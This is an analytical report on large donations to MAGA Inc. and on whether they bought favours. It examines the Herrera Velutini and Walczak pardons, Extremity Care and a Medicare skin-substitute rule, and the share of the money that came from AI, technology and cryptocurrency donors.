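Trump pardoned Herrera Velutini on January 15, according to the Justice Department's website, and news of the pardons for all three defendants came out the next day. *Trump Pardoned Venezuelan Billionaire After Family Offered Alina Habba $50 Million Deal* (Luckey, 2026) reports that he issued an amended version on January 20. That may be why a press release for the banker, *Justice Dismisses and Brings the Herrera Velutini Case to a Close* (MP Publishing, 2026), dates the pardon to a week before the judge dismissed the whole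 case on January 27.

Explaining the pardons, a White House official told NOTUS that the case was a "political prosecution" and that the investigation of Vázquez had begun ten days after she endorsed Trump in 2020. If politics had tainted the whole case, that would be a reason to pardon all three defendants, but the timing of the investigation doesn't show whether anyone offered or took a bribe. The explanation also fits poorly with the fact that prosecutors in Trump's own Justice Department were still defending the case and threatening a bribery trial that week.

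A White House official also told CBS News that the pardons and the donations were unrelated, according to a news article in a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The article wrongly says that Herrera Velutini and Rossini were convicted of wire fraud, a charge that prosecutors had dropped.

The plea deal had already cut Herrera Velutini's possible prison time by more than the pardon did. The pardon spared him a sentence of at most a year and lifted his conviction. The argument over Vázquez's statements is one explanation for the pardon's timing, since she faced the most immediate danger that week.

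### Other payments by the family

Later reporting found several other ways that money from the family or its businesses had reached people or projects close to Trump. Most details in the table come from Luckey, who draws on The New York Times, The Washington Post and Campaign Legal Center. The dates of Alina Habba's contract come from *Trump calls $50 million contract for ex-lawyer Habba Mildon ‘not acceptable’*, a Reuters report by Slattery and Ward (2026).

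| Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| MAGA Inc. | $2.5 million | December 31, 2024 |
| MAGA Inc. | $1 million | July 22, 2025 |
| Trump's White House ballroom | $2.5 million pledged, $835,000 of it paid by mid-October | September 23, 2025 |
| Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with Republican ties | $600,000 for work involving Bancrédito's holding company | October–December 2025 |
| Alina Habba, a former lawyer for Trump | $10 million a year for four years, plus bonuses | Signed in fall 2025, work began January 1, 2026 |

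Habba's contract is the largest item, worth more than 14 times the gifts to MAGA Inc. if it runs its full term. Habba was acting US attorney in New Jersey when she signed it with Concord Partners, a company Isabela Herrera had registered days earlier. Slattery and Ward report that the family guaranteed her more than $50 million, while Luckey describes $40 million in salary, with bonuses that could take the total above $50 million. Habba left the New Jersey post on December 8 and became an adviser to the attorney general the same day. She still held the adviser job when she started at Concord, two weeks before the pardon.

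Habba says that nobody paid her for a pardon and that she neither worked on one nor met anyone at the White House or the Justice Department about one. She also says the department approved her outside job. A White House official told the Times that she had no role in the pardon, according to The Dispute Index's *Alina Habba's $50 million Herrera family deal and Trump's pardon* (2026).

On October 31, 2026, Trump called the contract "totally obnoxious and outrageous" and said he had told Habba he did not want her to be paid. The Dispute Index adds that he reportedly told aides and allies she should give part of the money to his future presidential library or another entity tied to him. His anger suggests that he had not approved her terms, but it has little bearing on whether the donations influenced him.

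A critic can see these payments as the family trying every available route to the president. The more routes it tried, the harder it is to credit the result to any one of them, including the MAGA Inc. gifts. Kise's work for the defense also began before any of the payments in the table.

### Whose money Isabela Herrera gave

On February 17, 2026, Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate whether Herrera was a straw donor, someone who gives another person's money in their own name. Federal law bans this for everyone. Her father could not legally have given the money himself because he is a foreign national, but Herrera can donate because she is a US citizen.

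Campaign Legal Center's evidence is circumstantial. According to its complaint, Herrera was a 25-year-old self-employed financial consultant who had shown almost no interest in political giving before. Her father had the money and a motive. He had also just admitted to an offense involving foreign money in a Puerto Rico campaign, and prosecutors thought he had used an American citizen to draw less attention to his role there.

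This evidence makes an investigation reasonable, but it doesn't establish where the $3.5 million came from. A banker's daughter may have family wealth of her own that her occupation and past donations would not reveal. Bank records could show whether her father supplied the money.

### Elizabeth Fago and Paul Walczak

Paul Walczak, a former nursing home executive in Florida, pleaded guilty to tax offenses days after the 2024 election, before his mother, Elizabeth Fago, gave to MAGA Inc. According to a page by Senate Democrats, the payroll taxes he took out of doctors' and nurses' wages came to over $10.9 million. Prosecutors said he spent the money on luxuries, including a $2 million yacht.

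Walczak applied for a pardon around Inauguration Day. Vogel's New York Times investigation, *Trump Pardoned Tax Cheat After Mother Attended $1 Million Dinner*, reports that the application discussed both his offenses and his mother's politics, including the millions of dollars she had raised and her connection to an effort to publicize a diary belonging to a member of Biden's family. The Independent's *Trump pardoned a tax cheat* adds that the application argued prosecutors had gone after Walczak because of his mother's support for Trump.

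Fago's fundraising also helps explain how a prominent Republican could count as a new megadonor, since FEC records do not credit her with money she raised from others.

MAGA Inc. reported Fago's $1 million gift on April 3, 2025. She attended a donor dinner at Mar-a-Lago, probably the one held the next day. Later that month, a judge sentenced Walczak to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $4.4 million in restitution. Trump fully pardoned him 12 days after the sentencing and less than three weeks after the dinner, according to Mediaite's *Tax Evader Pardoned by Trump After Mom Attended $1M-Per-Plate Mar-a-Lago Dinner*. Walczak served no time, and the pardon freed him from paying the restitution.

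The application can't have mentioned Fago's $1 million gift, which she made more than two months later, but it did cite her earlier political work. It is therefore better evidence than the dates alone that her support for Trump was part of the case for clemency, though it doesn't show that this argument persuaded him.

Trump pardoned Walczak soon after the dinner, but Walczak was also sentenced between the two events. Until then he had no prison term to avoid, so a president who wanted to keep him out of prison might have acted at about that time even if Walczak's mother had not come to dinner. But Trump had left the application unanswered for more than two months before she donated.

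### The White House's account of Walczak's pardon

The White House has presented the pardon as an answer to a mother's plea for her son and as relief for a family it says the Biden administration targeted over its politics. Walczak's guilty plea does not rule out targeting, because prosecutors can single out a guilty person for political reasons. But proving it would take further evidence, such as cases where prosecutors chose not to charge other employers who had kept similar sums.

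The account of a mother's plea may well be true, and it comes close to what worries critics of the donor dinners. Many federal prisoners have a parent who would ask the president for mercy, but few of those parents can spend $1 million on an evening with him. If Fago raised her son's case at the dinner, her donation gave her an opportunity that other parents lacked, even if nobody promised her anything in return.

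Fago was later appointed to a committee that advises the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the head of Medicare and Medicaid, Mehmet Oz, on how to pay for and deliver care. The Revolving Door Project lists the appointment among the benefits she has received from the administration. As a healthcare executive, she also had ordinary qualifications for it.

### Inquiries in 2026

In 2026, three Democrats in Congress, Representatives Dave Min and Raul Ruiz and Senator Peter Welch, opened an inquiry into Trump's clemency. They wrote to 17 recipients to find out whether donations or intermediaries had helped them get it, NOTUS reports. In one letter, published by Min's office (2026), they asked when the recipient had first sought a pardon and set a May 22 deadline for replies. The three belonged to the minority party, so they could not force anyone to answer.

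In June, Rep. Dave Min and Sen. Peter Welch demanded that the pardon attorney's office and the White House preserve their clemency records, according to *Representative Dave Min and Senator Peter Welch Escalate Oversight Investigation* (2026), published by Min's office. Those records could show who recommended the two pardons and whether officials discussed the donations.

A June 2025 House Democratic memo that singled out Walczak estimated that Trump's pardons had deprived victims and taxpayers of $1.3 billion in payments. The White House spokesman Harrison Fields dismissed it as the work of "summer interns," according to Washington Examiner's *Democrats say Trump’s ‘pardon spree’ cheated crime victims out of $1.3 billion*. By August 2026 the estimate had risen to nearly $1.7 billion, according to a staff report announced in House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *New Judiciary Democrats Report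 Exposes MAGA’s Cash-for-Clemency Racket* (2026). Walczak's restitution is about 0.25 percent of that total.

Criticism has also come from outside the Democratic Party. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the growing number of pardons an "embarrassment," NOTUS reports.

In November 2026, House Democrats introduced a bill to increase scrutiny of pardons for a president's allies and donors. CBS News' *Congressional Democrats target Trump's "pardon industrial complex"* cites legal experts who said the bill would probably conflict with the Constitution, which leaves Congress little room to regulate clemency.

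## New donors from medicine, private equity, food and sport

Oliver Burckhardt, like Elizabeth Fago, gave to MAGA Inc. shortly before a donor dinner at Mar-a-Lago. He and Scott Madden own Extremity Care, which sells expensive wound coverings called skin substitutes. Each gave $2.5 million through the company on February 24, 2025. Five days later, Burckhardt attended the dinner, where he reportedly talked to Trump about the company. The administration later delayed and then dropped a Medicare rule that threatened Extremity Care's products. It also cut the price Medicare pays for them by roughly 90 percent.

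### What skin substitutes are and how Medicare paid for them

Doctors put skin substitutes on wounds that do not heal on their own, such as diabetic foot ulcers. Manufacturers make them from materials including placentas, infant foreskins, cadaver skin and fish skin, according to ClearHealthCosts (2025), a news site about medical prices. For the right patient, they can prevent an amputation. But they can fail if the underlying problem is poor circulation or nutrition, and some patients who did not need them have been hospitalized with infections.

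Private insurers generally do not cover the products, and private Medicare plans rarely do. The manufacturers therefore depend on traditional Medicare, the government-run insurance program for older and disabled Americans.

Medicare's payment rules rewarded high prices. Popular Information's *Days after $5 million donation to MAGA Inc., Trump freezes Medicare waste* explains that a company could set the rate for a new product's first six months, after which Medicare adjusted it to actual prices. Doctors could also get discounts of up to 45 percent from companies and still bill Medicare the full rate. A doctor who bought $10,000 worth of bandages at that discount would pay $5,500 and keep the $4,500 difference, so more expensive bandages earned the doctor more.

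In April 2023, Medicare began paying $6,497 per square inch for Zenith, a bandage sold by the manufacturer Legacy. When the rate fell to $2,746 after six months, Legacy introduced a nearly identical product, Impax, at $6,490. Medicare has spent more than $2.6 billion on the two products since 2022.

Medicare spending on skin substitutes rose from $256 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. Axios' *High-tech bandages prompt Medicare lobbying clash* (2025) cites a forecast of more than $15 billion for 2025. The forecast comes from an association of provider groups that earn bonuses for holding down Medicare spending, which gave them their own financial reason to want the products restricted.

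Extremity Care's products are among the expensive ones. Coll-e-Derm cost $11,051 per square inch and CompleteFT $7,812, while Apligraf, a product supported by scientific studies, cost $196.

### What the coverage rule would have done

The rule would have limited Medicare's coverage for diabetic foot ulcers and venous leg ulcers to 17 of the products, those with good evidence that they worked. Doctors would also have had to check for underlying causes, such as poor circulation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, found that scientific literature did not support Extremity Care's products, and Medicare would have stopped paying for them for either condition.

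Extremity Care objected that the rule rested on a "misunderstanding of wound healing mechanisms" and treated equivalent products differently. CMS answered that studies had found substantial differences between products, so each needed its own evidence.

Trump and many news reports attribute the rule to the Biden administration. ClearHealthCosts says this is untrue because the rule came from the seven contractors that administer Medicare claims in different parts of the country. But the contractors wrote it while Biden was president. CMS under Trump later announced the rule's delay and its withdrawal, so the Trump administration shares responsibility for those decisions.

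### From the gift to the delay

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before the November 2024 election | Trump shares a post attacking the coverage rule |
| January 24, 2025 | The rule's start moves from February 12 to April 13 |
| February 24, 2025 | Extremity Care gives MAGA Inc. $5 million |
| March 1, 2025 | Burckhardt attends the dinner at Mar-a-Lago |
| March 2, 2025 | Trump attacks the rule on Truth Social |
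| April 11, 2025 | CMS delays the rule to January 1, 2026 |
| July 14, 2025 | CMS proposes a large payment cut |
| October 21, 2025 | Burckhardt attends a donor dinner at the White House |
| October 31, 2025 | CMS makes the payment cut final |
| December 15, 2025 | CMS announces that an updated coverage rule will start on January 1 |
| December 24, 2025 | CMS withdraws the coverage rule |
| January 1, 2026 | The payment cut takes effect |

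Burckhardt spoke to the president about Extremity Care at the dinner, NBC News reports, citing The New York Times. This is the most direct evidence of influence. NBC does not report that William Ford or Elizabeth Fago had a similar conversation with him. The day after the dinner, Trump posted a graphic attacking the rule. ClearHealthCosts could not tell at the time who had made it, but the Times later identified it as an Extremity Care flyer, according to Public Citizen.

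According to the graphic, the rule would cause 431,429 amputations. That is more than two and a half times the number of people with diabetes who have amputations in the United States each year, which is about 160,000. The figure came from a company's flyer that Trump posted, so he probably had not relied on his own health officials for it.

But the gift cannot explain the rule's January delay, which came a month earlier as part of a general freeze on new regulations. Trump had also attacked the rule before the election, according to Preeya Pinto, a lawyer for the MASS Coalition, the industry group that Extremity Care and Legacy formed to fight it. Pinto represents an interested party, but she said so in March 2025, almost five months before MAGA Inc. disclosed the gift, so she was not answering a public accusation that the donation had changed Trump's mind.

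In its April statement, CMS (2025) attributed the second delay to a review of coverage policy under the new administration. New administrations often review their predecessors' rules. CMS wanted patients to keep access to products with "high quality evidence of effectiveness" and invited companies to submit studies by November 1. But the coverage rule already protected access to products with good evidence, so CMS's reason does not explain why Medicare should keep paying for the others during the review.

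The delay was lucrative for the industry. Between April and July, Medicare spent another $2.3 billion on skin substitutes, according to an analysis for the Times. Extremity Care's share is not public, but even 1 percent would be $23 million in sales, more than four times its gift. The rule would not have prevented all of this spending, because it covered only two conditions and would have left 17 products available.

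### The withdrawal and the payment cut

In December, CMS at first appeared ready to let the coverage rule take effect. Its notice, *Upcoming Update to the Final Local Coverage Determinations (LCDs)*, announced that all seven contractors would issue updated versions for January 1. The American Podiatric Medical Association's *Updates to Skin Substitute LCDs Effective January 1, 2026* (2025) reports that the new list had 18 covered products and 158 that Medicare would not cover. After months of review, the number of covered products had grown by only one.

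Nine days later, CMS announced the rule's withdrawal. It gave no explanation beyond a link to general information, according to HME News' *MACs withdraw new coverage policies for skin substitutes* (2025). This reversal is harder to explain than the April delay, because CMS had by then finished the review it had cited as the reason for that delay. The agency may have thought that the separate payment cut made the coverage limits unnecessary.

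Under the new system, Medicare pays $127.14 per square centimeter, or about $820 per square inch, which is 93 percent below the earlier price of Extremity Care's Coll-e-Derm and 90 percent below that of its CompleteFT. CMS expected the proposed version of the rule to reduce spending by $9.4 billion in 2026. The final rule also brought stricter documentation requirements and less tolerance for wasted product, according to Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS's *Medicare Skin Substitute (CTP) Update*.

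Extremity Care had tried hard to avoid this outcome. Its owners hired the lobbyist Brian Ballard, a Trump fundraiser and the former employer of Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, for $320,000 a year. The Times found that the company also gave $2.5 million toward the White House ballroom, and that the White House let it give anonymously. Popular Information's *Medicare freeze beneficiary secretly donates $2.5 million to Trump ballroom* adds that the MASS Coalition asked for a cap as high as $6,277 per square inch, nearly eight times what CMS had proposed. Burckhardt dined with Trump at the White House ten days before CMS published the final rule, which set a rate less than 2 percent above the proposed one.

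In January 2026, a coalition of skin substitute manufacturers sued the administration in Texas over the cut, claiming that CMS had unlawfully reclassified their products and lowered payments by 90 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Skin Substitute Makers Sue Medicare for Cutting Reimbursement* (2026). In March, the head of CMS, Mehmet Oz, said he was "highly confident" of winning and that the agency could have set tougher limits. He added that most skin substitutes "had no data that would support them being continued on any formulary," as quoted in Axios' *Billions at stake in growing feud over high-tech bandages* (2026). This resembles the argument for the coverage rule that his agency had withdrawn ten weeks earlier.

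Popular Information regards the payment cut as far more favorable to Extremity Care than the coverage rule, because Medicare still pays for the company's products. For the two kinds of ulcer, $820 is better for the company than no payment. But the coverage rule would have left payments for other wounds alone, while the cut applies to those too. Which one hurts Extremity Care more depends on its production costs and on how much product it sells for those other wounds.

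Other groups also pressed the government. The podiatrists' association opposed the payment change, and the manufacturer Organogenesis raised its lobbying spending by 55 percent to $300,000 in the third quarter of 2025. Tissue banks wanted a higher payment rate, and their trade association, AATB, expressed concern in *CMS Withdraws Local Coverage Determinations for Certain Skin Substitutes* (2025) that CMS had not offered one. With so many companies and doctors lobbying, the December withdrawal is difficult to credit to one company's gifts.

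### Why some counts give $15 million

Extremity Care gave MAGA Inc. $5 million, although some accounts put the figure at $15 million. The larger number comes from an early count in Public Citizen's *Trump's MAGA Inc. SuperPAC Donor List is Littered with Corporate and Billionaire* (2025), which credits it to the company "and affiliates." Five entries in MAGA Inc.'s mid-2025 filing add up to exactly that amount:

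| Entry | Amount | Included in the committee's total |
|---|---|---|
| Extremity Care LLC | $5 million | Yes |
| Buco One, LLC | $2.5 million | No |
| Oliver Burckhardt, owner of Buco One | $2.5 million | No |
| Collie Paw Holding LLC | $2.5 million | No |
| Scott Madden, owner of Collie Paw | $2.5 million | No |

The extra entries show whose money it was. How a committee reports a gift from a limited liability company (LLC) depends on how the company is taxed. If it is taxed as a corporation, the company itself is the donor, so the filing lists $1 million from Altria Client Services, LLC without naming an owner. If it is taxed as a partnership, the committee must divide the gift among the partners. Extremity Care's partners are companies with a single owner each, so its gift appears under the company, its partners and their owners.

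The page subtotals confirm that MAGA Inc. received the money only once. The page that lists both Burckhardt and Buco One has a subtotal of $34,212, the value of an event sponsorship by another company. If the two entries represented new money, the subtotal would be more than $5 million.

Public Citizen later put the amount from Extremity Care at $5 million. It also lowered the total from healthcare companies and executives from $21 million to $12 million, and the number of million-dollar donors from more than 70 to 58. Even on the corrected figures, Extremity Care supplied over 40 percent of the healthcare money.

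The Federal Election Commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* describes a complaint against Make America Great Again, Again!, an earlier pro-Trump super PAC with the same treasurer as MAGA Inc. The complaint alleged that an LLC had concealed the investor William Pulte as the real donor of $500,000 in 2021, and that the committee had knowingly accepted his money in the LLC's name. The commission closed the case after accepting a settlement with the committee. In Extremity Care's case, the filing names both of the company's owners.

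### A reported earlier gift

The National Memo, a left-leaning news site, reports that Extremity Care had already given $2 million to Trump's super PAC in the fall of 2024. If that is right, Burckhardt and Madden may not be new megadonors, since an even split would be $1 million each, four times the most that NBC's test would allow. The earlier gift would also weaken the argument from Trump's pre-election post, because he might have shared that post after a gift as well.

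The evidence for the earlier gift is weak. The gift does not appear in the earlier MAGA Inc.'s report for October 17 to November 25, 2024, although a gift made in early fall would be in a previous report. The National Memo also places Extremity Care in San Antonio, Texas, while the FEC filing lists an address in Conshohocken, Pennsylvania. NBC, which searched FEC records for earlier giving, treats both owners as new donors.

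### Ben Landa and other medical donors

NBC counts "a handful" of medical executives among the new megadonors but identifies few of them. Frederick Cooper, chief executive of QOL Medical, could be another. He gave $2 million two days after Extremity Care's gift. The filing does not show what he had previously given to other committees, so he may equally be an established donor.

Ben Landa built one of the largest nursing home operations in New York. He gave MAGA Inc. $5 million in August 2025, and Trump nominated him as ambassador to Hungary the following January, NOTUS reports. Nursing home operators have an interest in federal health spending, but NOTUS names no particular decision that Landa wanted. He did not respond to its questions.

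The nomination clearly benefits the donor, but it does not show that Trump promised the post in return for the money. Presidents of both parties have long nominated major donors as ambassadors, subject to Senate confirmation. This custom makes the nomination less unusual, but it also gives wealthy people who want to be ambassadors an obvious reason to donate.

### Konstantin Sokolov

Konstantin Sokolov, a private equity investor, gave more than $11 million, over 1,000 times as much as any of his earlier gifts. Only the Brockmans gave more among the donors on NBC's list.

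Neither NBC nor NOTUS reports any specific government decision that Sokolov wanted or received. Private equity investors' interest in tax and financial regulation does little to explain his gifts, since thousands of wealthy people share it and gave MAGA Inc. nothing. He also gave an undisclosed amount toward the White House ballroom. A wish to help Republicans keep Congress in the midterms could explain his gifts to the super PAC, but not the one for the ballroom. The ballroom gift suggests that he wanted to support Trump personally or win his favor, but it doesn't show what he hoped to gain, if anything.

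### Lynsi Snyder-Ellingson, Jerry Jones and Todd Boehly

NBC mentions no business before the government for three other well-known donors. Lynsi Snyder-Ellingson, the president and owner of In-N-Out Burger, gave $2 million in April 2025. It appears to be her first disclosed personal political donation, although the company had donated before. There is no report that she asked for anything or that the administration made a decision to benefit In-N-Out, though any large restaurant chain has an interest in federal policy on wages, taxes and immigration.

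Jerry Jones, the owner of the Dallas Cowboys, gave $1 million on January 9, 2025, eleven days before the inauguration. The team declined to elaborate. NBC does not report that he sought or received any favor.

Jones does not strictly meet NBC's one-tenth test, because he made one six-figure donation in 2016, and any six-figure sum is at least a tenth of $1 million. Neither does Elizabeth Fago, who gave $100,000 to the Republican National Committee in 2002. NBC's article also names Jones in a looser category, people who gave Trump's side $1 million or more for the first time. The 2025 gifts were the largest on record for both Jones and Fago.

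Todd Boehly, an investor who co-owns several popular sports teams, is in the same looser category. NBC reports that he gave at least $1 million in late 2024 or 2025, but not the exact amount or date. MAGA Inc.'s filing for the first half of 2025 has no entry under his name, so he gave at another time or through a company. NBC does not connect him to any federal decision.

The public record shows large gifts from Sokolov, Snyder-Ellingson, Jones and Boehly, but no known favor to any of them. They may have liked Trump, wanted Republicans to keep Congress or hoped for goodwill that might be useful later. Their gifts also make the size and novelty of a donation alone weaker evidence that a donor wants a favor, since people with no evident request increased their giving as suddenly as people with a great deal at stake.

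## AI and technology money that NBC's test did not capture

The AI and technology figures on NBC's list are the Brockmans, Alex Karp and William Ford, who together gave MAGA Inc. $27.25 million. That is 8.9 percent of the $305 million the committee raised between the 2024 election and the end of 2025. The Brockmans gave 92 percent of the $27.25 million, and Karp's and Ford's gifts together make up less than 1 percent of what MAGA Inc. raised.

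NBC's list leaves out companies and established megadonors. Adding them raises the known share from technology and cryptocurrency to about a third. Most of the increase comes from cryptocurrency, and AI's share rises only to about 10 percent.

### Sorting the donors

The table counts technology companies, people who founded them, run them or sit on their boards, and investors who mainly back them. Each donor appears in one column:

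- **AI:** the donor's main company mostly sells AI.
- **Cryptocurrency:** the donor's main business is digital coins, or services and investments built on them.
- **Other technology:** everyone else.

The table sorts donors into columns by their business, regardless of the form of their gift. Chase Zimmerman, for example, gave $1.5 million in digital coins, but the table leaves him out because nothing in the filing shows that his company works in cryptocurrency.

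| Donor | AI | Other technology | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman (OpenAI) | $25.0 million | | |
| Tools for Humanity | $5.0 million | | |
| Alex Karp (Palantir) | $1.0 million | | |
| Asha Jadeja, venture capitalist | | $5.1 million | |
| Elon Musk (SpaceX) | | $5.0 million | |
| Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) | | $3.0 million | |
| Ben Horowitz (Andreessen Horowitz) | | $3.0 million | |
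| Jared Isaacman (Shift4, a payments company) | | $2.0 million | |
| William Ford (General Atlantic) | | $1.25 million | |
| AMD, a chipmaker | | $1.0 million | |
| Tim Draper, Antonio Gracias, Jan Koum and Jeff Skoll | | $4.0 million | |
| Foris Dax, parent of Crypto.com | | | $30.0 million |
| 18 smaller cryptocurrency donors | | | $17.6 million |
| **Total** | **$31.0 million** | **$24.4 million** | **$47.6 million** |
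| **Share of $305 million** | **10.2%** | **8.0%** | **15.6%** |

The three columns add up to $103 million, or 34 percent of the total, but the real share is probably higher. The two rows of smaller donors come from MAGA Inc.'s filing for the first half of 2025, which lists every large donor. For the rest of the period, the table includes only gifts that news organizations and watchdogs have singled out. Some of the $21 million from Securing American Greatness, which does not disclose its donors, could also have come from technology donors.

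The four donors who share a row gave about $1 million each. Draper is a venture capitalist, Gracias runs an investment firm that has backed Musk's companies, Koum co-founded WhatsApp, and Skoll was eBay's first president. The largest of the smaller cryptocurrency donors were the exchange Blockchain.com ($5 million), Ondo Finance ($2.1 million) and the investment firm Paradigm ($1.2 million). Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who founded the exchange Gemini and count as one donor, gave bitcoin that sold for about $1 million.

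The table counts gifts of digital coins once, but the committee's first-half total includes about $2.9 million of them twice, under the donors' names and again under Gemini, which sold the coins.

### How much the sorting matters

Some donors could reasonably go in a different column. Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman co-founded, makes devices that scan people's eyes to prove they are human. The Brennan Center calls it an AI company, but it also helped create the cryptocurrency Worldcoin. Moving it to the cryptocurrency column would cut AI's share to 8.5 percent.

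Counting AMD, Musk and the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz as AI donors would raise the AI total to $43 million, or 14 percent. AMD sells chips for AI data centers as well as for ordinary computers. Musk owned the AI company xAI when he gave, although the filing lists him as chief executive of SpaceX. Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in AI.

The table omits a few doubtful cases. The filing does not describe the business of RapidX Labs or Solios, which gave $1 million each. Including both would raise the combined share by less than 1 percentage point. Including Jeff Yass, who gave $16 million, would raise it from 34 to 39 percent. His trading firm owns part of ByteDance, but trading is its main business and he does not sit on ByteDance's board.

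### Two donors behind most of the AI money

Of the $31 million in the AI column, $30 million comes from two donors close to OpenAI, the Brockmans and Tools for Humanity. The other $1 million comes from Karp. Altman is OpenAI's chief executive, but Tools for Humanity is a separate company, so its gift does not contradict OpenAI's statement that it has never given to a super PAC.

Describing the money as support from the AI industry in general is therefore misleading. The first-half filing lists no gift from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon or OpenAI itself. The only gift counted as AI money in those six months came from Tools for Humanity, and it was less than 3 percent of what MAGA Inc. took in. AI became a major source of the committee's money on a single day in September 2025, when the Brockmans gave.

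The committee had tried to attract more of this money with the "Crypto & AI Innovators Dinner" in May 2025, which Public Citizen's *MEMO* (2025) lists at $1.5 million a plate. The filing shows one gift of that size, from Zimmerman ten days before the dinner, and no gifts from AI companies that spring. Guests may, however, have paid at other times or prices.

### Gifts before the inauguration

Many of the technology donors in the first-half filing gave in January 2025, before Trump took office. Eighteen of the donors in the table gave between January 6 and January 17. Their combined $17 million was a third of what the technology and cryptocurrency donors gave in the whole half-year. AMD and Tools for Humanity both gave on January 14.

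The timing suggests that the donors wanted a good start with the new administration. AMD had a clear reason to want one, because the government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.

Technology and cryptocurrency donors supplied a larger share of MAGA Inc.'s income as 2025 went on. They gave about 29 percent of it in the first half of the year. From July 1 to December 22, the Brockmans, Jadeja, Isaacman and Crypto.com's parent company alone gave $51 million, half of the roughly $102 million that the committee reported.

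### Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz

Elon Musk gave $5 million on June 27, 2025, a few weeks after a public falling-out with Trump. The Brennan Center notes that he had recently expressed regret over the feud. Days after the donation, he attacked Trump's budget bill again and promised to support Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who had opposed the bill.

SpaceX is a major federal contractor, so Musk, like Karp, had to donate his own money rather than the company's. His $5 million was less than 8 percent of the more than $65 million he gave to federal candidates and committees that year.

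Andreessen and Horowitz each gave MAGA Inc. $500,000 in early February 2025 and $2.5 million on March 31. NOTUS describes Andreessen as an adviser to Trump. Their firm has interests in both AI and cryptocurrency, so their gifts are hard to assign to one issue. The firm has given $50 million to Leading the Future, more than eight times what the two men gave MAGA Inc. through 2025.

### Jared Isaacman and NASA

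Isaacman gave $1 million on June 30, 2025, and another $1 million in September (Schouten, 2026, *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*). He later became head of NASA. The Brennan Center counts him among the large donors who received an individual benefit from Trump.

The timing of Isaacman's gifts is more suggestive than in the usual case of a donor who gets a government post. Trump withdrew Isaacman's nomination a month before the first gift and nominated him again in November, after the second. The donations cannot explain why Trump first chose him in December 2024, before either gift. They could have helped him regain the nomination, but so could better relations between Trump and Musk, an ally of Isaacman, or a decision by Trump that his first choice had been right.

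Isaacman gave another $1 million in June 2026, according to *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc builds stockpile of more than $400 million* (Singh, 2026). He was already running NASA by then, so the gift could not have been an attempt to get the job.

### Asha Jadeja's explanation

Few of the new donors have explained why they gave. NOTUS sought comment from the new megadonors it had identified, and only Jadeja and OpenAI replied. The $5 million Jadeja gave in the fall of 2025 was her first seven-figure federal gift.

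In an email, she wrote that she had been a Democrat for 30 years but was "really spooked" by the Biden administration's immigration policies and its refusal to discuss Biden's health. She also criticized Democrats for opposing ID requirements at the polls. She praised Trump for mostly closing the border and attracting foreign investment, and said she liked the super PAC's polling data. She wrote that giving to MAGA Inc. brings no special privileges "except sincere thank you."

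None of her stated reasons concerns AI or any other technology policy. Her case shows a weakness of sector totals, which classify donors by where they made their money, even though a venture capitalist, for example, may donate because she cares more about the border than about rules for startups.

Her public posts suggest other interests, including partnerships between the United States and India and a proposed wealth tax in California. She has also shared photographs of herself with Vice President JD Vance, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The one with Johnson dates from August 2025, before her $5 million gift. The photographs show that she could meet senior Republicans, but not that she asked them for anything or that her donations got her the meetings.

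### Crypto.com and its regulators

Foris Dax gave MAGA Inc. $10 million on February 14, 2025, and another $20 million in the second half of the year. Its only earlier political contribution was $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The $30 million is about 15 times what Crypto.com spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

The company had two important matters before federal regulators. One was a dispute with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments such as stocks. Crypto.com sued the agency in October 2024 to stop it from treating the company's tokens as securities, which would have brought them under stricter rules. In March 2025, weeks after the first gift, the SEC decided not to pursue enforcement.

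Other companies besides Crypto.com benefited from a friendlier SEC. Public Citizen found two cryptocurrency companies among MAGA Inc.'s million-dollar donors whose SEC investigations had ended by August 2025. Critics can read this as evidence that donors received favors, but it also fits a general change of policy, because the administration favored the whole industry. Comparing these donors with similar companies that gave nothing would help distinguish between the two explanations.

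The other matter concerned prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcomes of events, including sports. In February 2026, the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission announced that the federal government intended to regulate these markets itself and shut out the states. NOTUS called this a "massive win" for Crypto.com, which had lobbied the commission. The policy resembles the federal preemption that AI companies want. It would also help Kalshi and Polymarket, two larger prediction markets that have both taken on Donald Trump Jr. as an adviser.

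Crypto.com's parent remained among MAGA Inc.'s biggest donors in late 2026. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, a data page built from FEC filings, names it first, alongside the longtime Republican donor Miriam Adelson.

### MAGA Inc.'s technology money in 2026

MAGA Inc. raised another $170.3 million in 2026 through November 23, bringing its total since the 2024 election to about $475 million. The $31 million in the AI column is 6.5 percent of that total. AI's share has therefore fallen unless AI donors made large new gifts in 2026, and there is no public sign of another gift on the scale of the Brockmans' $25 million.

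Cryptocurrency donors, however, kept giving. The Winklevoss twins gave $10 million in bitcoin in June 2026, about ten times their earlier gift, according to Singh. *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money*, a September article by Crosby and Sims (2026) for Popular Information, argues that the committee has repeatedly received large gifts from people and companies that were seeking favorable treatment or had recently received it. That describes several of the donors in the table, but Jadeja's account suggests it may not describe all of them.

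### Where AI executives gave instead

Musk was the largest political donor among AI company owners in 2026. Between July and mid-October, he gave at least $276 million to help Republicans in the midterms. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, takes the figure from The New York Times and adds that a significant part went to a super PAC supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas. Musk's total was far more than MAGA Inc. raised in the first eleven months of the year. He had said in the spring of 2025 that he would cut back on political spending.

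Leaders of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, have given money to both sides of the argument over Trump and AI. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that promotes AI safeguards, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Karp gave the same amount to MAGA Inc., and the Brockmans gave 25 times as much to Leading the Future.

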